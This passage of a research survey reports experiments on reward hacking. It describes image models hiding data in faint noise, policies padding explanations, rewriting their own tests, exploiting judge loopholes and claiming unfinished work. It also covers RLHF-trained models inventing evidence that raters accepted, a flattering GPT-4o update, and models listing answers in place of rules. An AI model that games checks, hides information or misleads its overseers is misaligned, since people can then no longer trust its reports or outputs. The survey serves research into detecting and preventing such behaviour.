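The researchers then damaged the maps to find out where the information was. Random noise too faint for people to see, typically 3 levels out of 256, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in faint, pixel-level variation, with little in the parts of the map that people can read.

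In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a tree into two places in a photograph and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. They could also make tiny adjustments to almost any map until G produced a photograph of their choice. The adjustments needed became smaller as training went on, so G had become more sensitive to faint signals while F learned to produce them.

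### Removing the hidden signal

Even when a little noise destroys the hidden signal, distorting images during training may not stop a system from hiding one. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) studied systems that edit faces, for example by adding glasses. In one case, the edited face lost its wrinkles and moles, but they came back when the same system removed the glasses. The researchers tried blurring, flipping and rotating the edited images during training, but the system could still rebuild the original face from an edited one that did not show these details. When they required the system to leave a face unchanged if no edit was requested, it tended to make no edits at all.

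They made hiding unnecessary by passing the fine details of the original face directly to the last stages of the generator and adding a second discriminator that examined only fine detail. The edited faces then kept their wrinkles and moles. Chu and colleagues had suggested a similar solution for maps, using an extra image channel where the system could store the missing information openly.

Filtering has worked in a different setting. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) used CycleGAN to make artificial microscope images of cell nuclei for training another program to outline nuclei in real images. The system starts from a mask, a drawing that marks where each nucleus should be. In a severe case of hiding, the generated image showed only one nucleus, yet the system rebuilt the complete mask from it. The discriminator had no basis for penalising the missing nuclei,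 since an image with fewer nuclei looks just as real.

Utz and colleagues applied a low-pass filter to each generated image before the system rebuilt the mask. The filter removed fine detail by deleting the highest 50% of spatial frequencies, and the researchers found no hidden signal afterwards. They compared the filter with two earlier fixes, added noise and a denoising network, by training the outlining program on each set of images. The F1 scores below combine the share of detected nuclei that are real with the share of real nuclei that the program finds.

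| Source of the training images | F1, looser matching | F1, stricter matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| With added noise | 50.3 | 44.5 |
| With a denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| With the low-pass filter | 74.0 | 67.4 |

The filter and the denoising network both helped, and the filter needed much less computation. Results with added noise varied widely across its three runs, probably because the noise made training unstable. A second, simpler set of images showed less hiding to begin with, and the filter raised the looser score only from 92.1 to 94.1.

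Blurring removes fine detail, as the filter does, yet it failed on faces while the filter worked on nuclei. One possible reason is that a mask consists of simple shapes, which a visible image of nuclei can convey. A face editor has to restore wrinkles and moles, and if the edited face does not show them, the system can restore them only by storing them in some other form.

### Missing nuclei and invented tumours

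A translated medical image that looks real but has the wrong content could lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained CycleGAN to turn one type of brain scan into another, and varied how many of the example scans showed tumours. When few of the examples showed tumours, the system removed tumours from patients' scans, and when many did, it added tumours to healthy ones. Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret such images directly.

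The discriminator's role explains both errors. It assesses whether an image could belong to the collection of examples, without any information about the particular patient. If the collection contains no tumours, a faithful translation of a tumour looks out of place. The requirement to rebuild the original image ought to stop the system from removing the tumour, since it has to restore the tumour afterwards. But a system that can store a roof's black dots in a plain grey patch might store a tumour in the same way.

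Removing the hidden signal would not necessarily make such a scan safe for a doctor to read, because the scan must also match the patient. After Utz and colleagues applied their filter, the generated images still differed from the masks they came from. However, the rebuilt masks now matched the images, including where the images departed from the original masks, so the researchers could use each image and its rebuilt mask as a correct pair for training. Such pairs are enough to train a program to outline nuclei, because it can learn as much from an invented cell as from a real one.

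## Training experiments in which the true objective is also measured

Researchers discovered the flipped answers of compressed models and the dots hidden in CycleGAN's maps by examining finished systems. Other experiments measure such problems during training. A flawed checker supplies the reward while a better checker scores the same outputs, but the policy never receives the better checker's scores. If the two sets of scores diverge, the experimenters can see when this happened and what the policy was writing at the time. This design only works for tasks that have a better checker, so most of this evidence comes from arithmetic, short programs and artificial rules.

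### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, is the historical precedent for this design. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with six billion parameters as the true objective and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

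The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team described the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The formulas were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

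where α describes the early gain and β how fast it wears away, both estimated from the data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1, at d = 2 and has lost the whole gain by d = 4. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

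Larger proxies and more comparison data led to better gold scores. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so the penalty acted like early stopping, though the team warned that this might depend on the training settings. The paper also shows that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly, so that kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score fell.

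The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold near that point. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for a similar gain, so distances are not comparable across methods. The gold model was a reward model of the same GPT-3 type as its proxies, whereas human raters make mistakes of their own. Later experiments have replaced the gold model with answers that a program can verify exactly. They also vary the kind of error the checker makes, which the 2022 formulas combine into two fitted numbers.

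### Exact reasons for access decisions

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a language model to explain access-control decisions. A fixed list of rules, called a gate, allows or blocks each request from a software agent. A request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A program can run the gate on every combination and work out exactly which features settled any decision.

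A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any feature would remove that guarantee. Suppose a gate's only rule is that guests may not delete files. When a guest tries to delete a file, the minimal sufficient reason is the pair "guest" and "delete", because guests may do other things and other users may delete files. When an employee reads a file, there are two minimal sufficient reasons, "employee" and "read", because either fact guarantees permission by itself.

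The policy explains a decision, and a program extracts the features that the explanation cites. Precision is the share of those features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The exact reward is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Here are three explanations of why the gate blocked the guest, ignoring penalties. The last column gives the score from a common substitute, which checks only whether the cited features are sufficient.

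| Features cited | Precision | Recall | Exact reward | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest, delete | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guest | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Below 1 |
| All ten | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The sufficiency check gives full marks for listing everything, and so ranks the third explanation above the second, which is the wrong way round.

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven degraded verifiers, each with a fault in a different part of the scoring. One checks only whether the explanation states the right decision, one checks sufficiency, and one checks recall but not precision. A fourth randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited. Of the remaining three, one treats related features as the same, one uses a gate with one rule missing, and one relies on a language model to pick out the cited features.

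Before any training, the researchers tested the verifiers on prepared explanations of 60 requests. They calculated each verifier's selection error, the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations can state the same correct decision. The sufficiency check had a selection error of 0.208. A verifier with one important rule missing got 10.1% of all 124,416 decisions wrong, but its selection error was only 0.042 because it still ranked most pairs of explanations correctly.

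### What training did

The policy was Qwen3-4B. After fine-tuning on example explanations, it scored 0.731 on 96 requests from gates kept out of training. The researchers then trained it for 150 steps against each verifier. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
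| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Related features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing | 0.023–0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090, from a separate audit | 0.865 |

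Training on the exact reward raised the average to 0.871. When trained against the sufficiency check, the policy learned to pad its explanations. In the first run, the check's score was 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, although the explanations became shorter. In one late example, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered. Training against the recall-only check, which also doesn't detect padding, produced the same behaviour.

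The policy soon stopped learning from outcome-only checking. The training method samples eight explanations of a request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight usually scored the same, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The true reward ended close to where it started.

Noise impaired learning. With a 5% error rate per feature, the result was close to that of exact training, but at 15% and 30% the policy finished below its starting point. These per-feature rates understate the noise, because with ten features and a 15% chance of error on each, about 80% of explanations contain at least one error. Tolerance for noise also depends on the training method. An earlier version of the training program, which did not limit the size of its updates, collapsed to a true reward of 0.083 at the same noise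 level.

Errors that mostly preserved the ranking did little or no harm. The verifier with a missing rule gave scores of 0.619 and 0.458 at the end of training, far below the true rewards of 0.875 and 0.840, but the policy still improved. One of the two runs with merged features lost slightly more than the researchers had counted as harmless.

### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in different software and repeated the work in eight further configurations, some with a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The same four patterns appeared. True reward was lower with the sufficiency check than with exact training in all ten replication runs, and in seven of them the difference was more than two standard errors. The number of cited features rose every time.

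The size of the loss did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision, longer training and the number of trained parameters, but none accounted for the difference. A more competent starting model can be easier to corrupt. When the researchers raised Phi's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, its loss grew from 0.017 to 0.087. A verifier that no longer provides a learning signal is not necessarily safe. In one outcome-only run, the model lost 0.094 through drift while its reward stayed near the maximum.

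The audit therefore seems more useful for comparing verifiers than for forecasting how much they will cost. On the original runs, the researchers fitted the relation

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that give a signal.

β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the replication, the values were 0.57 and 0.18. Optimistic errors were again more harmful, but a developer who used the original numbers would have overestimated the loss about threefold or more. The relation also does not account for whether a particular policy can find the error.

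A further test on real access policies also casts some doubt on the exact reward. The learned policy trained on the sufficiency check still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its combined score was 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the policies trained on the exact reward. Even a score that a program computes without error can be a poor summary of what people want from an explanation.

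### Which loophole a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured both how often a policy produces worthless answers and how often the verifier accepts them. Auditing the verifier alone would miss the first. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", that language-model judges sometimes accept as correct solutions to maths problems. For each kind, they calculated its "exposure" by multiplying the share of the policy's answers that took this form by the share of those that the judge accepted. At 256 answers per training step, a kind that makes up 2% of the answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step.

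The main experiment had 36 runs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges, while a rule-based checker measured the true objective. In 12 runs, the policy learned to exploit a trick. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before training six further runs with only two tricks available, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six.

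All the exploitation happened on hard problems. When only one of eight answers passes, it receives a training weight of about 2.5, but when six pass, each receives about 0.5. Training therefore reinforces a successful trick most strongly on problems where honest attempts usually fail.

The researchers had to plant the tricks during fine-tuning because only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any of them. Runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The results help predict which loophole a policy will exploit first, but give little idea of how often it would find one unaided.

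### Weak tests in common use

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used real weak tests, with no planted exploit. The researcher preregistered the main questions and criteria. Each model was trained twice on 250 short Python tasks. One version earned its reward from the tests supplied with each task, about three on average, and the other from about 105 extra tests per task. Each version had five seeds and 400 training steps, and the experiment covered three model families of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The study then used the extra tests to score both versions on 292 other tasks.

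In the main family, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the resulting models were 0.20 points worse on the other tasks. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, below the preregistered margin of 1.5. Five seeds were too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than that margin, so a modest loss remains possible.

The researcher flagged the riskiest tasks before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the original model and calculating what share of those passing the weak tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of accepted errors during training. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of rewarded programs were accepted errors, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

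The original models already made most of these mistakes. In 9 of the 11 most persistent cases, the typical wrong output appeared among the original models' accepted errors at least as often as among the trained models' accepted errors. Training kept rewarding the mistakes but did not make them more common. By contrast, in the digit-replacement task of Moya and colleagues, where accepted errors do increase, the hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8% on average.

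Training on weak tests may also have done some damage that isn't visible in the average. On 47 of the test tasks with weak supplied tests, the models trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other two families.

The extra tests sometimes rejected correct code. The researcher reviewed all 2,821 accepted errors in the main family, and successive rounds of human rulings lowered the estimated share with real bugs from 68.8% to 47.6%. An experiment that treats a better checker as the truth can therefore overstate cheating, because it counts that checker's mistakes against the policy.

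### A policy that can edit its own test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on number puzzles and let it edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test that checks its answer. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, the policy has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target, such as 3 × 5 + 7. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. The policy can cheat by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

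The researchers trained eight models on 4,000 puzzles using reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The team then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 worked solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they had kept every solution that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. That was enough to change the outcome for some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles, although Llama 3.1-8B hardly ever cheated. When the team removed the bad examples before fine-tuning the Qwen model, its cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

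In another test, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that contained cheating. Qwen2.5-3B eventually cheated on about 19% of puzzles when the share was 5%, and on roughly half when it was 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, but took longer when fewer examples contained cheating.

The examples also influenced how the model cheated. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without these examples changed the target instead.

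Some of the behaviour carried over to ordinary programming tasks. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 4% of its programs that passed the visible tests; afterwards, it cheated in 41%. The trained models copied expected values from the tests, much as some RLVR-trained models list labels instead of stating a rule. These rates are approximate because another language model judged which programs cheated, and its agreement with people was moderate to substantial.

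*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with demonstrations, 10% of which cheated. It also found that a policy trained only on the proxy reward quickly learned to exploit it. Both results depend on the policy being able to edit the test.

### Rewards that leave out the answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded case citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers. After one training run on 476 questions, they tested the model on 320 others from 16 kinds of task. Accuracy fell from 50.0%, which is chance level, to 7.2%. The share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, while the average length rose from 107 words to 193.

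The paper describes this as strategic abstention, but the cap of 256 tokens (word fragments) per response may have cut off the answers. The model had to put its answer at the end, and the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, more than the cap allowed. By the end of training, responses were using all 256 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations without testing the model under a higher cap.

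How bad the result looks also depends on how a missing answer is scored. The paper's measure of true reward gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Its reported rates imply that true reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, because the model stopped giving wrong answers as well as right ones.

A policy can also learn to report work it has not done. In *CoHARL*, a paper on training software agents, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) mention an early pilot in which they rewarded an eight-billion-parameter policy using a mixture of tests and a judge's verdicts. "Fabricated completion" rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps. This presumably means claiming to have finished a task without doing so, but the paper does not define the term or give the sample size or number of runs. The pilot suggests that such behaviour can increase very quickly, but the paper gives too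 little detail to support a general rate.

### How much noise is tolerable

Several of these results seem to conflict with those in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, where Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs while deliberately corrupting the test results. Qwen3 8B, trained with three to six seeds per noise level, scored within one percentage point of clean training on 90 validation problems at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. Its score dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. The confidence interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the paper now says that these results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

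This noise was unusually easy for training to withstand. With probability p, Plesner and colleagues reversed every test result for a whole group of answers to the same problem, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. A reversal flips the direction of that group's update, so the average update, before the training program applies its usual limits, is 1 − 2p times the clean one. At 20% noise, it is 60% of its normal size and still in the right direction. When they instead corrupted individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best score for Qwen3 8B was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, though the 0.864 comes from only two seeds.

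Plesner and colleagues also tried language models as verifiers, whose errors depend on what the policy writes. A policy trained against a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.871, and one trained against a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.704, compared with 0.900 for clean training. These were single runs, and the two verifiers differed in both how often they erred and what kind of errors they made. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not represent persistent blind spots, such as a sufficiency check that always rewards padding.

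But a checker can repeat the same error without doing much harm. The weak Python tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, and the models trained on them lost almost no performance on average, probably because a wrong program that passed earned the same reward as a correct one, so the policy had little to gain by switching to wrong programs. Under the sufficiency check, however, padding earned more than a precise but incomplete explanation, and in the number puzzle, rewriting the test worked even when the policy could not find a solution.

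None of the policies in these experiments had more than nine billion parameters, and many of the comparisons rest on one or two runs. It is unclear which way the results would change with larger models. In the 2022 OpenAI experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In the number puzzle, the models that cheated most after fine-tuning on the full set of examples had seven or eight billion parameters, while the smaller models' cheating rates stayed below 20%. However, Llama 3.1-8B was among the most resistant to cheating.

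## Experiments with human raters, and a dispute over one of them

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of a policy fooling its raters, now mainly of historical interest. The work, done with DeepMind, used an early form of RLHF in which a person compared pairs of video clips of an agent. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. In another task, a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to stay in front of it without touching it, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

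OpenAI gave this as a single example and didn't say how often such tricks occurred. The developers also caught this one. To find out whether training produces errors that people miss, researchers need tasks with known answers and raters who don't know those answers.

### Wrong answers that raters accepted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues set up two tasks of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They argue that RLHF can make a model more misleading even if nobody intends it. In the prover–verifier games, by contrast, the sneaky prover had instructions to mislead.

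The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A policy based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, and each problem had about 34 tests on average.

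For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters check programs. Raters in a pilot had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

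The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
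|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the rise in that column. Raters judging the reading answers chose between two options, and they did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. Approval that rises because raters accept more errors fits the definition of deceptive inflation.

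Carelessness does not seem to explain the raters' errors, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The study did not vary the raters' skill, so it is unclear how experts would have done.

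The raters' comments suggest how training changed the reading model's arguments. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model offered statistics that the paper describes as fabricated, and a rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. The original model sometimes defended one option at the start of its argument and the other at the end, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their errors of cause and effect were harder to spot.

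On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters tried but only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the suite. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and raters who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests.

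Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. They concluded that methods for detecting planted deception may not work on unintended deception. Alternatively, the RLHF model may not have represented its programs as wrong, leaving nothing for the probe to detect.

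### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They posted their re-examination on a forum on 1 December 2025, and a version appeared in the blog track of ICLR 2026. They had planned to build on the experiment, and ran its code for the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

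Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut the passages severely during training, with a length setting of 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it rated roughly 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the questions. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument without any of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the passage.

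This explains how a policy that cannot learn to be right may still learn to persuade. Suppose 12% of the shortened passages contain the answer. A policy that gets all of those right and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5, or 56%, only six points better than guessing on every question. A reward model that isn't given the passage cannot reliably reward even that improvement, so the policy can increase its reward almost only by making its arguments more convincing.

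Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They had to switch to Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts longer texts. They also asked the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reward and accuracy now rose together. They report accuracy rising from 49% to 72% in one part of the article and from 36% to 70% in another. The original model had finished at about 50%.

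Another run kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so the run showed no reward hacking by the critics' test. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result, although the article's summary gives it as the only cause. The new model or the new instructions presumably mattered too, but no run separated them. The test is also narrower than the original claim, because a policy might still become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat any of the human evaluations, so they have shown that the effect on the reward model disappeared, but not whether the effect on the raters would have disappeared too.

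### What survives

Wen's team replied in the forum version that they had never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also argued that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They called the experiment a model organism, a problem created in the laboratory for study. They stood by the word "unintended" but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

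The critics object that the paper mentions none of these limits and calls its method "a standard RLHF pipeline". The earlier work Wen's team cites as precedent also gave judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. The defence seems stronger for the reward model than for the policy. Many raters skim, but a developer would have little reason to train a model on questions about text it mostly cannot see.

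Nobody disputes that the 45 raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but critics question whether normal training would produce such models. The answer differs between the three settings. With the general reward model, the corrected run suggests that normal training would not. The critics did not rerun the task-specific setting, but the same doubt applies because its reward model also lacked the passage.

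The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut short about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. The critics did not retrain these models either, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. Rewarding programs for passing a few easy tests is also a realistic flaw in training. But this setting had only ten raters, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

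Chandna and colleagues describe their own evidence as "not comprehensive". They had an academic budget, and each of their longer runs took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They argue that the disputed experiment shows little about how often normal training with paid raters leads a model to mislead. They do not question that rewarding approval creates an incentive to do so.

### Other training on people's approval

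Later studies do not settle this, because none repeats the reading experiment with its faults removed and human raters at the end. They do show that a policy can become misleading even when it has the relevant facts. Liang and colleagues trained sales chatbots that could see the product table. After training on customer satisfaction, the association between the table and the model's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the test with 200 people, the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return their purchase, was 64% for this model and 23% for the one trained on feedback given after the outcome. Satisfaction also rose while true utility fell in simulated restaurant and course recommendations. But the training feedback came from simulated customers, and real raters might have rewarded something different.

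*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used real people's reactions and checked accuracy separately. British adults gave their opinion on a political issue before and after a model tried to persuade them. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much people's beliefs would change. At each turn, a language model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Selecting replies this way with two open Llama models increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

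The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims. The selected replies contained about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the conditions with more claims tended to persuade people more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.51 points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Their method selected replies without retraining the policy, and aimed for persuasion rather than approval. The results therefore show that rewarding people's reactions can reduce accuracy somewhat, but not how much accuracy a policy would lose if it were trained on that reward for thousands of steps.

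Companies have also trained models on approval from ordinary users, and the critics accept that the incentive to mislead has already caused trouble there. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They added this score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the models on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts increased by 9.7% when the new score had a low weight and by 28% at a higher weight. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and pushing the heart score too far led the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues scored helpfulness with another reward model and did not report whether answers became less correct.

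*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, concludes that user signals such as a thumbs-up are unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the reward model came to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers kept the reward model's scores only for ranking candidate answers.

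OpenAI used a similar signal in an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, which it began to reverse three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main reward signal. Because the update contained several other changes, it is unclear from this incident how much the ratings contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites other studies in which some forms of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, grew stronger after training on human preferences.

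## What tests of released models show

Companies rarely publish the rewards they train on, so outsiders mostly have to judge a finished model by its outputs. They can, for example, give the model a task whose checker has a known gap and see whether its answers exploit that gap.

### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and their cars, and asked for a short logical rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" also gives the right labels, but it only lists the trains, so it can't be used to classify a new one.

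A verifier that checks only the labels accepts both the rule about red cars and the list of trains. To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car, leave the colours and other attributes unchanged, and check the same answers again. The rule still passes, but the list fails because it refers to a train by its old name. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one.

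The table shows some of the results. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks once, and the last column adds the shortcuts to the true solutions.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest 250 tasks: solved | Hardest 250 tasks: accepted by a label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
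| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

GPT-5 Nano solved almost none of the hardest tasks, but a label check would rank it far above GPT-5 on them. Shortcuts were also more common when a model did more reasoning. GPT-5 Mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

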